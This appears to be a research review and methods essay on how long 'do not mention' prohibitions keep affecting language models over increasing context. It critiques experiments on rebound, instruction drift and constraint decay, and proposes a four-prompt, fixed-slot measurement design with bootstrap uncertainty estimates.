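| Model | L50, semantic | L50, syntactic | L50, repetitive | Area, semantic | Area, syntactic | Area, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
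| LFM2-350M | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
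| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The ranking of the fillers holds on average, with mean areas of 2.7, 2.2 and 1.5 bits, but only four of the nine models (Pythia, OPT, Llama and GPT-NeoX) follow it by this measure. In BLOOM, repetitive filler had the largest area.

All but one of the L50 values lie between 0.04 and 0.23, so in those cases the rebound halved within the first quarter of the load scale. The exception is 0.95 for GPT-OSS-20B with repetitive filler, which means little because the area was 0.00, so there was no rebound to halve.

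A load of 0.23 is harder to convert into tokens. Mann and colleagues describe the prompts as balanced across conditions. If that includes length, each of the twelve lengths takes up about a twelfth of the scale, and a load of 0.23 corresponds to 2 to 4 tokens of filler. If the lengths were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1,024, it would correspond to about 235 tokens.

Either way, the early decline doesn't fit the abstract that Mann and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They wrote that rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors". Their later abstract for CogSci, a cognitive science conference, keeps the claim about semantic distractors but drops the one about length. The regression included a coefficient for load that could have settled the matter, but the published tables list only the differences between models.

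GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound. In the regression, its surprisal difference averaged 10.7 bits less than BLOOM's. BLOOM's average was at most about 3.2 bits, the mean of its three areas, so GPT-OSS-20B's average must be around −7.5 bits or lower. The forbidden word was therefore much less probable after shorter filler than after the longest filler.

A prohibition that holds at first and then fades would produce this pattern, but some peculiarity in how the model handles short plain-text prompts might also produce it. The surprisal difference can't distinguish the two. Mann and colleagues suspect the model's synthetic training data or its architecture.

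### What the baseline cancels out

The surprisal difference compares prompts that contain the prohibition with longer prompts that also contain it. Mann and colleagues chose this baseline because they expected the prohibition to have lost most of its effect in the longest prompts, leaving the forbidden word at its natural probability. But the experiment was meant to test whether the prohibition loses its effect.

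This choice also forces the curve to end close to zero, whatever the filler has done to the prohibition, because each model's results at the greatest loads are compared with their own average. Any effect that stays constant from 0 to 1,024 tokens disappears from the measure.

To see how much this can hide, suppose that "sheep" would be equally probable at every length without the instruction. Naming the word raises its log-probability by 3 bits at first, and this effect halves every 64 tokens. The prohibition itself lowers the log-probability by 5 bits at every length in model A and has no effect in model B.

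| Filler tokens | Model A, compared with no instruction | Model B, compared with no instruction | Surprisal difference in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| 64 | −3.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 128 | −4.25 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | −5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Model A follows the prohibition throughout, and the prohibited word is always less probable than if it had not been mentioned. Model B does not follow the prohibition at all. The surprisal difference rebounds by 3 bits in both models.

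Mentioning the forbidden word would be enough to produce positive values through ordinary priming. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give higher logits to any token that has already occurred in the prompt, even a random one. The results for individual models also fit this explanation. The three largest average areas belong to GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM-560M and OPT-2.7B, which are all base models. They were not trained to follow instructions, so the higher probability they give the forbidden word is hardly a failure to do so.

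Grammar is another problem when the filler is short. With no filler, the prompt ends in the forbidden word, so the test measures how likely the model is to write "sheep" twice in a row. Filler of one, two or four tokens is too short for most full sentences. A noun is likely after "cows and" but unlikely after "cows and pigs are", and this difference can change a word's surprisal by many bits. If most of the rebound disappears over the first few tokens, some of that decline may reflect where the filler stops.

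Filler can also affect the word's probability directly. Text about cows and pigs makes "sheep" more probable than text about nothing in particular does, even if no instruction mentions sheep. As the formula is written, the baseline averages over all three kinds of filler, so semantic filler could score highest for this reason alone. The GPT-2 baseline is also flawed because it relies on the longest prompts, which don't fit in the model's context window.

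The suppression score would remove several of these problems, because the neutral prompt has the same length of filler, but Mann and colleagues give no values for it. The score also couldn't isolate the effect of "do not", because the neutral prompts omit the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. A score of −2 would show that the instruction had backfired overall, but the word might have become even more probable if the prompt had named it without forbidding it.

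*Literature Review*, a blog post about the study, raises a different objection, that a model may give the forbidden word a high probability because it is about to generate a promise not to mention that word. This would matter in a test that counted words in whole replies, but it matters less here because Mann and colleagues measured only the next token, and such a promise would begin with a word like "Okay".

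### Does a sharper sense of tone make the effect last longer?

In a second experiment, Mann and colleagues measured how much more probability each model assigned to a neutral continuation than to a negative one about the same thing. The difference in log-probability was 11.3 bits for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 10.1 for BLOOM-560M, but only 6.5 for Qwen3-14B and 5.7 for GPT-NeoX-20B.

This polarity score correlated with L50 at about 0.44. Mann and colleagues suggest that models with more nuanced representations may be less able to suppress a concept over long contexts.

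The evidence for this is weak. If the correlation uses one point for each of the nine models, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Counting each kind of filler separately would give 27 points and a probability of about 2%, but the points wouldn't be independent because each model's polarity score would appear three times. A model's polarity score could also be high just because the neutral sentences use more common phrases.

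Models with a larger area also tended to have a higher L50. This is partly arithmetic, because if two curves start at the same height, the one that falls more slowly has the larger area.

### Attention heads that raise or lower the word

To look for a mechanism, Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured the effect on the forbidden word. By their count, 26.7% of the heads raised the word's probability, 29.7% lowered it and 43.7% made little difference. Most effects were small, and about 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound effect. The largest changes reached about 4 logits. An increase of 4 logits multiplies the probability of an improbable word by about 55.

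The heads in layers 0 to 7 suppressed the forbidden word on average, and those from layer 20 on had little effect. The middle layers contained both strong suppressing heads and strong amplifying heads. Mann and colleagues describe the early layers as suppressing the word as instructed and heads in the middle layers as partly reversing this. But they found the strongest suppressing heads around layers 8 to 13, overlapping with the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17.

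The experiment also doesn't show whether any of these heads respond to the prohibition itself, because it had no prompts that named the word without forbidding it. A head that raises "sheep" after "Do not mention sheep" might be reacting to any earlier mention of the word, and would then do the same after "Tell me about sheep".

Adding up the effects of single heads can also mislead, because changes in copy suppression can partly offset the removal of a head. Disabling heads also doesn't test the feed-forward networks, which accounted for most of the difference between success and failure in the last layer of the model that Rana studied. Mann and colleagues don't report how the heads' effects change with the length of the filler, so this analysis doesn't explain why the rebound fades.

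### Instructions over eight rounds of conversation

Longer conversations give more direct evidence on whether instructions weaken. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction at the start of the context meant to apply to the whole conversation. For example, one copy might be told to answer in French and the other to sound very happy.

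The experiment used 100 system prompts, each with a program that scored answers from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between chatbots with randomly paired prompts. One prompt told a chatbot to speak French. In the round being tested, a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, replaced the other chatbot's message, and a program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

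In conversation with another chatbot, Llama-2-70B-chat followed its system prompt less and less as the conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. Llama also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never received. It could only have picked this up from the other chatbot's messages, which supplied more and more examples of different behaviour, so distance from the system prompt doesn't fully explain the decline.

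Looking for an explanation, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that one head of Llama-2-7B gave to the system prompt over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly constant while the model was writing an answer and dropped sharply from one answer to the next. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share would fall gradually with each new token, whoever had written it. A 100-token prompt would get half of the attention after 100 more tokens and a fifth after 400.

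One possible explanation for this pattern is geometric. In a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks, the vectors of tokens the model generates provably stay close to a region set by the system prompt. The vectors of text from another writer can point in new directions and enlarge that region. If real models behave similarly, filler that a researcher inserts would weaken an instruction more than the same amount of the model's own writing. However, the proof covers only the region the vectors occupy, and its connection to attention rests on intuition.

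Li and colleagues note that they have shown only that attention and obedience decline together. They then artificially raised the attention on the system prompt. If the prompt's share of attention in a head is π, their method changes it to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and reduces the other shares so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32.

The attention method made the model follow its instructions better but answer exam questions somewhat less accurately. For the same loss of accuracy, it worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt before some of the messages. It was more effective than repetition early in the conversation, but less effective later on.

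The experiment shows that attention on an instruction can affect whether a model follows it, but not that falling attention caused the drift. Extra attention might help even if the drift came from imitating the other chatbot. Li and colleagues count rounds rather than tokens, so their results don't show how much of the decline occurs within the first 1,024 tokens.

### Prohibitions and requirements over 25 turns

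The instructions in that experiment mostly told the model to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared requirements with prohibitions in the same conversation. Twelve models worked through a simulated debugging job. At turn 2, each model opened a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as including the incident ID INC-08453 in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however".

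After 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 turns, a message asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule. Most combinations of model, length and condition had 30 runs. In the basic condition, Mistral Large 3, a large model from the French company Mistral AI, obeyed four of the rules at these rates:

| Turn | No bullet points | No code blocks | No "however" | Include the ID |
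|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 97% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 100% | 100% |

The fall from 73% to 33% is unlikely to be chance. With 30 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56–86% and 19–51%. But the context already averaged 2,639 tokens at turn 5, more than two and a half times 1,024, so the whole decline happened in contexts longer than Mann and colleagues' filler.

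Results for individual rules are available for three other models. Qwen 3.5 resembled Mistral on bullet points, with compliance falling from 60% to 10%, and it always included the ID. Compliance by Nvidia's Nemotron fell from 77% to 43% by turn 10 but was back at 63% by turn 25. Google's Gemma 4 broke no rule in 178 basic runs and used bullet points in only 2 of 185 runs with longer contexts, so a prohibition does not always fade, even over thousands of tokens.

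Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the results for individual rules only partly fit this pattern. In all four models, the ban on "however" held in at least 90% of runs at every length. Qwen ended its responses with a required tag in only 23% to 47% of basic runs. The decay mainly affects one prohibition and, in Mistral, also a second, the ban on code blocks.

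One likely reason is that models tend more strongly towards some forbidden behaviours than others. Chatbots often use bullet points in reports, whereas a technical report may rarely need the word "however". In Rana's experiment, too, the model broke a prohibition more often when the forbidden word was more probable to begin with. Gamage had no runs without the rules, so it is unknown how often the models would have written "however" if it had been allowed.

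The scoring also makes a prohibition harder to obey than a requirement. A single bullet point anywhere in the report counts as a violation, while one mention of the ID is enough to comply. Suppose each line of a 50-line report has the same small, independent chance of starting with a bullet. Raising that chance from 0.6% to 2.2% would be enough to produce the fall from 73% to 33%. Real bullet points come in groups, so this exaggerates the effect. Still, Gamage didn't adjust for the length of the reports, and a longer report gives a model more chances to break a prohibition.

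### Length, content and the model's own example

In a second condition, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context. This brought the average context at turn 5 to 12,623 tokens, and the longest contexts reached about 35,000. Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 was 50% with the descriptions and 73% without them. At turn 16 it was 43% with them and 33% without, and at turn 25 it was 20% in both conditions. The extra tokens, about 10,000, may have reduced compliance early in the conversation, but they made no clear difference later.

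A third condition tested whether the length or the content of the added text was responsible for the rise in failures. It replaced the tool descriptions with padding in the same format but unrelated to cloud computing. Gamage ran it on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. With the tool descriptions, the failure rate had risen by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini and 7.3 in Llama. Padding accounted for 38% of the rise in Gemini and none of it in Llama, even though it was somewhat longer than the descriptions it replaced. In these two models, the content of the added text mattered more than its length.

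This fits poorly with Gamage's explanation that the added tokens dilute attention on the rules. Gamage presents the mechanism as a hypothesis and didn't measure attention, which commercial models don't expose. In a regression, the number of tokens predicted failure and the number of turns didn't, which supports the explanation. But neutral padding should dilute attention too. Neither of the models given neutral padding is among the four with results for individual rules, so the cause of Mistral's decline remains untested.

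Another plausible explanation is that the model imitates its earlier answers. Each response stays in the context, so if Mistral uses bullet points at turn 10, it has an example to copy at turn 16. Every response with the ID is also an example of including the ID. Imitation would therefore make a model more likely to keep following a requirement, and more likely to break a prohibition again once it has broken it, even if its attention to the rules didn't change.

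Gamage replies that imitation would have led models to follow requirements at uniformly high rates from turn 5, whereas some failed to follow them early on. This isn't a strong objection, because a model needs time to build up examples to imitate. In the basic condition, Nemotron included the ID in 37% of reports at turn 5, 83% at turn 10 and 100% at turn 25, which is about what imitation would produce. Gamage notes that replacing the earlier responses with ones that obey every rule could separate the two explanations.

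The other eight models have only an overall failure rate, the share of reports that broke at least one rule. Between turns 5 and 25 of the basic condition, this rate rose from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. GPT-4.1's rate varied between 3% and 33% without a trend, and GPT-4o-mini failed every time. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model. None of the three conditions tested this, but Li and colleagues found that repeating a system prompt helped.

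### Two effects that fade at different rates

As more text followed the prohibition, the forbidden word became less probable in most of the models that Mann and colleagues tested, but forbidden bullet points became more common in three of the four models for which Gamage reports results for each rule. These two main results seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the effect of naming a word and the effect of forbidding it fade at different rates.

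Suppose that naming "boats" raises the word's log-probability by 3 bits and that this effect halves every 200 tokens. The prohibition lowers it by 5 bits, but that effect halves every 50 tokens.

| Filler tokens | Effect of naming the word | Effect of forbidding it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| 32 | +2.7 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 64 | +2.4 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| 128 | +1.9 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
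| 256 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| 512 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| 1,024 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The prohibition on "boats" works at first but begins to backfire after about 50 tokens. The net effect peaks at around 180 tokens, when "boats" is more than twice as likely as it would be if nobody had mentioned it. By 1,024 tokens, almost nothing is left of either effect. Someone who tested only 0 and 1,024 tokens would conclude that the prohibition works and then wears off, and would miss the rebound in between.

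If we swap the two half-lives, the instruction never backfires. The boost from naming the word fades first, so "boats" becomes even less probable, reaching −2.8 bits at about 85 tokens, before slowly returning to normal. Whether the instruction backfires therefore depends on which effect lasts longer and on how strong each is at the start.

Priming by mention and obedience to the prohibition may fade at different rates. Priming needs only the earlier word, and any later text that matches the word's context or topic can revive it. To obey the prohibition, the model must connect the word with "do not mention" and use that connection each time it is about to write the word. The rates could also depend on the filler. Text about harbours, for example, may keep reviving "boats" without reinforcing the prohibition.

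Neither experiment separately measured the force of a prohibition and the priming caused by mentioning what is prohibited. The surprisal difference combines the two effects and cancels whatever lasts to the end of the filler. The test with a ban on bullet points measures the force of a prohibition with little priming, because naming "bullet points" doesn't put an actual bullet into the context.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the boost from naming a word fades early in a 1,024-token context, while a prohibition can weaken over thousands of tokens. If the boost fades first, the instruction would not backfire. But this comparison spans different models, rules and measures, and the surprisal difference would not reveal a small boost that lasts beyond 1,024 tokens.

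The ban on "however" is the closest to a direct test in long contexts, because the rule names the word it forbids. Mistral obeyed it in all 30 basic runs at turn 25, though by then it was using bullet points in four out of five reports.

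## How should the persistence of a forbidden word be measured?

Researchers can test how long a forbidden word keeps affecting a model by measuring the word's probability at the same point in a sentence after increasing amounts of filler. Comparing four prompts that differ only in their instruction separates the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of naming it. Each part of this design has a precedent, but none of the experiments described so far combines them all.

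### Four prompts

Suppose the forbidden word is "boats" and the comparison word is "flowers". Each prompt begins "Write about a day in a small town." and continues with one of these sentences:

| Condition | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Word absent | You may mention flowers. |
| Word mentioned | You may mention boats. |
| Word forbidden | Do not mention boats. |
| Another word forbidden | Do not mention flowers. |

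We measure the log-probability of "boats" after each of the four prompts. Its value after the mentioned prompt minus its value after the absent one gives the priming effect of the mention, and its value after the forbidden prompt minus its value after the mentioned one gives the effect of the prohibition. The fourth prompt, which forbids flowers, shows how any prohibition changes the log-probability of "boats", perhaps by making the model write more cautiously. If forbidding flowers lowers it by 0.5 bits compared with the absent prompt, and forbidding boats lowers it by 3 bits compared with the mentioned prompt, only 2.5 of those 3 bits are specific to boats.

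The four sentences have the same number of words, so "boats" and the filler should stay at the same positions. The same prompts can also measure "flowers", with the roles of the two words reversed.

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single respect. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair revealed more of what models can do than judging each sentence alone.

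Ramnauth and Scassellati's five prompts are the closest precedent, and they also included an unrelated prohibition. But their "mentioned" prompt told the model to include the concept, so comparing it with the forbidden prompt measures the effect of the request as well as the effect of the prohibition. Even "You may mention boats" hints that boats would be welcome. The experiment is therefore worth repeating with a sentence that names boats without inviting the model to mention them, such as "An earlier text mentioned boats." If the two versions give different results, part of the prohibition's apparent effect comes from the wording of the comparison prompt.

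### The same slot after every filler

After the filler, every prompt ends with the same unfinished sentence, such as "On the way home she saw some", and we measure the probability that the next word is "boats". Armeni and colleagues similarly ended all their intervening texts with the same words. Without this shared ending, a change in the word's probability could be due only to where the filler stopped.

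Each longer filler should be made by adding text to the front of a shorter one, so that the 128-token filler ends with the 16-token filler and the 1,024-token filler ends with the 128-token filler. This keeps the text just before the slot the same at every length except 0. Cutting only between sentences will make some fillers a few tokens longer or shorter than planned, so the analysis should use their actual lengths.

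All four prompts get identical filler, which must not contain "boats", "boat" or closely related words such as "ferry" and "sailing". These words could prime "boats" by themselves, and they might do so more strongly when "boats" has already appeared in the prompt. The filler should also contain no other prohibitions, because they could interfere with the first.

Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) show in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* how much the content of added text can matter. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and put the same text of up to 1,000 tokens before both. They then checked whether GPT-2 and five OPT models still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

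Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia had almost no effect on accuracy, however many there were. Grammatical sentences that tested the same rule as the pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When the added sentences broke that rule, the largest model's accuracy fell by more than 70 points at lengths above 700 tokens.

For a forbidden word, filler on an unrelated subject is therefore the best starting point, and filler about harbours should be tested in a separate experiment. Each word should also be tested with several filler passages, since any one passage may happen to make the word more or less likely.

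With an instruction-tuned model, the filler and the slot should be in the model's own reply, because the prohibition applies to what the model writes. The prompt also needs the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the reply. Rana reran his experiments partly because the first version left these markers out.

### Counting every form of the word

A model can write "boats", "Boats" or "BOATS", with or without a leading space, and these forms may be different tokens or sequences of tokens. Rana adds up the probabilities of all these forms. For a form with several tokens, he multiplies the tokens' probabilities.

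Rana also multiplies each form's probability by the probability that the word ends there, meaning that the next token doesn't begin with a letter or digit. Otherwise, a measurement of "Paris" would include "Parisian". With this step, the forms can't overlap and their total probability can't exceed 1. In the first version of the paper they did overlap, so he had to cap the total at 1.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, explain why the end of the word is easy to miss. Most models store a space at the start of a token, so they don't predict the space after a word until the next step. In their example, "I was a mat in France", the token for "mat" is also the first token of "matron", which is much more likely after "I was a". If the token has a probability of 0.02 and "ron" follows it 95% of the time, the word "mat" has a probability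 of at most 0.001.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same mistake in many studies and give this correction:

probability of the word = product of its tokens' probabilities × P(the word ends there) / P(a new word begins at the slot)

We need the last term because the model might first extend the word before the slot, for example by turning "some" into "somewhere". All four prompts have the same words before the slot, so this term should be similar in each and mostly cancel when we compare them. The term for the end of the word may not cancel when we compare "boats" with another word. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses, the correction significantly changed the measured values but not the conclusions.

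The measure also needs a rule for punctuation. Oh and Schuler define words by the spaces around them, so "boats" followed by a full stop counts as a different word from "boats". Rana's rule fits this slot better because the sentence could easily end after "she saw some boats".

The prohibition may also cover related words. *Don't Say It!* (2026), which tests language models on the party game Taboo, tells them to avoid the forbidden words and any word with the same root. With "Do not mention boats", it is less clear whether "boat" and "boating" are also forbidden, so the probability of each word should be reported separately. If "boats" becomes less likely while "boat" becomes more likely, the model may be avoiding only the exact word in the instruction.

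Mann and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using only single-token words. But this excludes most rare words, and a word that is one token in one model may be two in another.

Rounding can matter when effects are small. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores a value between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. For a logit of that size, one step is 0.18 bits. Rana ran the same prompts in different batches and found that the probabilities differed by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18. It is safer to compute the probabilities in 32-bit precision, as Rana did for his checks.

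### Token counts and the context window

The results should be plotted against token counts on a logarithmic axis. Percentile ranks, which Mann and colleagues used, don't show the distance in tokens. Tokens should be counted with each model's own tokenizer, because the same passage can be 1,024 tokens for one model and 1,100 for another.

The distance between the word and the slot can always be plotted on a logarithmic axis because, unlike the filler length, it is never zero. If each word and full stop is one token, the full stop and "On the way home she saw some" separate "boats" from the slot by eight tokens when there is no filler. Filler of 0, 16, 128 and 1,024 tokens then gives distances of 8, 24, 136 and 1,032.

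GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens has to hold the rest of the prompt as well as the filler. The two opening sentences take about 14 tokens, the unfinished sentence takes 7, and we also have to append "boats" to check whether the word ends there. This leaves 1,002 tokens for filler, or slightly fewer if "boats" is more than one token. Sinha and colleagues stopped at 1,000 tokens for this reason, and 960 would leave a safer margin. In models that use a chat template, the template also takes space.

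The program should stop with an error if a prompt is too long. If it silently cuts off the beginning, the instruction disappears and all four prompts become the same text. The probabilities will then match apart from rounding, so both priming and the prohibition will seem to have worn off completely. Results that match this closely in all four conditions are therefore a warning sign that the prompts may have been cut off.

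### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment gives the following invented base-2 log-probabilities for "boats". When the prompt forbids flowers, "boats" stays at −14 throughout, the same as in the absent prompt, so we don't need to correct for the general effect of prohibitions.

| Filler tokens | Absent | Mentioned | Forbidden | Priming | Prohibition | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
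| 0 | −14 | −6 | −9 | +8 | −3 | +5 |
| 16 | −14 | −8 | −10 | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| 128 | −14 | −10 | −11 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| 1,024 | −14 | −12 | −12.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Priming is the mentioned column minus the absent one, the prohibition's effect is forbidden minus mentioned, and the net effect is forbidden minus absent.

Without filler, the forbidden word, "boats", has a log-probability of −9. This is 3.5 bits higher than after 1,024 tokens of filler, 5 bits higher than if the prompt had never named boats, and 3 bits lower than if it had named them without forbidding them. So the prohibition makes "boats" eight times less likely than a mere mention would, but the instruction as a whole makes it 32 times more likely than no mention would. Comparing only with the longest filler would show neither effect.

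The prohibition's effect starts at 3 bits and halves to 1.5 at about 45 tokens. We get this length by interpolation, since 1.5 bits is midway between the effect's values at 16 and 128 tokens. Those lengths are three doublings apart, so the midpoint is one and a half doublings from 16. Priming halves from 8 bits to 4 at exactly 128 tokens, so in this example the prohibition fades faster than the priming it is meant to counteract.

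The net effect halves at 256 tokens, later than either priming or the prohibition, because the prohibition offsets less of the priming as it weakens. If the longest filler were used as the baseline, the effect would appear to halve at about 76 tokens, which is not the half-length of priming, the prohibition or the net effect.

In a real model, the prohibition could easily be stronger than the priming. The net effect would then be negative, but the same subtractions would still separate the two effects.

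### What counts as persistence?

The half-length of priming depends on the unit of measurement. Measured in bits, priming halves at 128 tokens, but the probability of "boats" in the mentioned prompt falls from 1/64 to 1/256 within the first 16 tokens, so more than half of the boost in probability is gone by then. Bits are better for comparing words because they measure how many times more likely a word has become, but a user who wants to know how often the word will appear needs the probability.

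The half-length also depends on the starting point. Without filler, the slot comes right after the instruction, which may be an unusual place for a new sentence. Starting from the effect at 16 tokens instead raises the half-length from 45 to 128 tokens for the prohibition and from 128 to about 362 for priming. A report should state which starting point it uses, and preferably give the half-length for both.

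Some curves don't fall to half their starting value within the 1,024 tokens measured. If an effect falls from 6 bits to 4 by 1,024 tokens, the half-length is "more than 1,024 tokens", with 67% of the effect remaining. Estimating an exact half-length would assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range. For curves that start near zero or change sign, a half-length means little, and the effect in bits at each length, with its uncertainty, is more informative.

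A straight line fitted against the logarithm of distance gives another summary, the number of bits lost per doubling. In the example, priming loses two-thirds of a bit with each doubling from 16 tokens on. The prohibition loses a third of a bit per doubling at first and a sixth later, so a single slope describes it less well. The line also shouldn't be used beyond the measured lengths, because it eventually crosses zero, while a real effect may level off.

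### How certain is a half-length?

An experiment with 100 forbidden words, ten fillers for each word and twelve lengths would produce 12,000 measurements per condition. These measurements would not be independent, because anything peculiar about a word such as "boats" could affect all 120 of its measurements.

In one regression by Mann and colleagues, the surprisal difference was 0.37 bits larger for GPT-NeoX-20B than for BLOOM-560M, with a standard error of 0.05, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A second regression, which allowed for correlated errors, gave the same difference but a standard error of 0.47. With that standard error, a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 44% of the time.

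One way to handle the problem is to resample whole words, a form of the method called the bootstrap. It takes four steps:

1. Draw 100 words at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the measurements for each word that was drawn.
3. Recompute the average curves and their half-lengths.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

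Rana resampled prompts in this way because 16 answers to the same prompt are not independent. In the first version of his paper, he resampled individual answers.

We should take the differences between conditions for each word, with the same filler, before averaging across words. This cancels baseline differences, such as one word having a log-probability of −14 in the absent prompt and another −9. The prohibition's effect may still vary between words. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 bits, 100 words give a standard error of 0.2 bits and a 95% interval of about ±0.4 bits. The remaining half a bit at 1,024 tokens in the example would then be barely distinguishable from zero.

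To test whether the prohibition fades faster than priming, we should compare their half-lengths within each resample, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one half-length is shorter in nearly every resample. Resamples in which an effect never falls to half within the range still count as "more than 1,024" in the ranking. Dropping them would make the effect look shorter-lived than it is.

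A regression can use all the lengths together. Sinha and colleagues fitted one that included the logarithm of the added text's length, let the effect of length depend on the kind of text, and gave each set of test sentences its own starting level. For a forbidden word, the corresponding regression would let the slope against log distance differ between the four conditions and give each word its own starting level and slopes.

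### Has the model forgotten, or is it disobeying?

If the prohibition's effect shrinks, the model may no longer be able to recall the instruction, or it may still be able to report the instruction but not follow it. To distinguish these cases, we can ask the model at every context length which word, if any, it was told not to mention.

A question asking the model to restate the rule has to go into a separate copy of the conversation. Otherwise the question and answer would become part of the context and could remind the model of the rule. Kruthof (2026) used this method in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints while a simulated user pressed for changes such as more novelty or an extra component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a copy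 of the conversation, then continued the original without that exchange.

The models could restate the constraints almost perfectly, but often violated them anyway. In some conversations under pressure, a model could restate the constraints but broke or stretched at least one in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations under pressure where this happened ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. A program can search for a forbidden word, which largely avoids this disagreement between judges.

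Kruthof's results also show that a recall check can underestimate recall when answers are cut off. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall only 81.2% of what it should, but many of its answers had reached the output limit before they were complete. With a higher limit, it scored 100%.

If only one word in the instruction stands out, a model could pass the check by naming it. Asking the same question after all four prompts prevents this. The right answers are "none" after the absent and mentioned prompts, "boats" after the forbidden prompt and "flowers" after the fourth. A model that answers "boats" after "You may mention boats" recalls the word but not what the prompt said about it.

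A correct answer shows that the model can find the prohibition when asked about it. As Kruthof notes, the question doesn't test memory in the human sense, because the text is still in the context. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model used the instruction when it reached the slot. The recitation test by Du and colleagues had the same limitation.

A wrong answer is even weaker evidence. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities models gave to words and sentences with the models' answers to questions about them. The answers often didn't match the probabilities, and the match got worse as the questions became less like simple next-word prediction. They concluded that a failed answer doesn't prove a model lacks the knowledge. If a model can't name the forbidden word but "boats" is still 3 bits less likely than in the mentioned prompt, the prohibition is still affecting its predictions.

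Base models may not answer questions, so for them the copy can end with "The word I was told not to mention is", and we can compare the probabilities of "boats" and "flowers" as the next word.

### Probabilities, generated text, probes and attention

The probability at a fixed slot is only one of four possible measurements, and each tells us something different:

| Measurement | What it shows | Main weakness |
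|---|---|---|
| Probability at a fixed slot | How likely the model is to write the word at that point | The model might never have written that sentence |
| Generated text | Whether the word actually appears | Rare words require a very large number of samples |
| Probe | Whether a classifier can find the word or rule in the model's vectors | The model may not use what the classifier finds |
| Attention | How much a head draws directly on the word's position | It doesn't show whether the word becomes more or less likely |

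Of these, the slot probability is the most sensitive to small changes. At −12.5 bits, "boats" would appear at the slot about once in 5,800 samples, so measuring it well by counting words in generated text would take tens of thousands of samples. But the slot probability requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models. Asking a model how likely a word is doesn't solve this, for the reasons Hu and Levy give.

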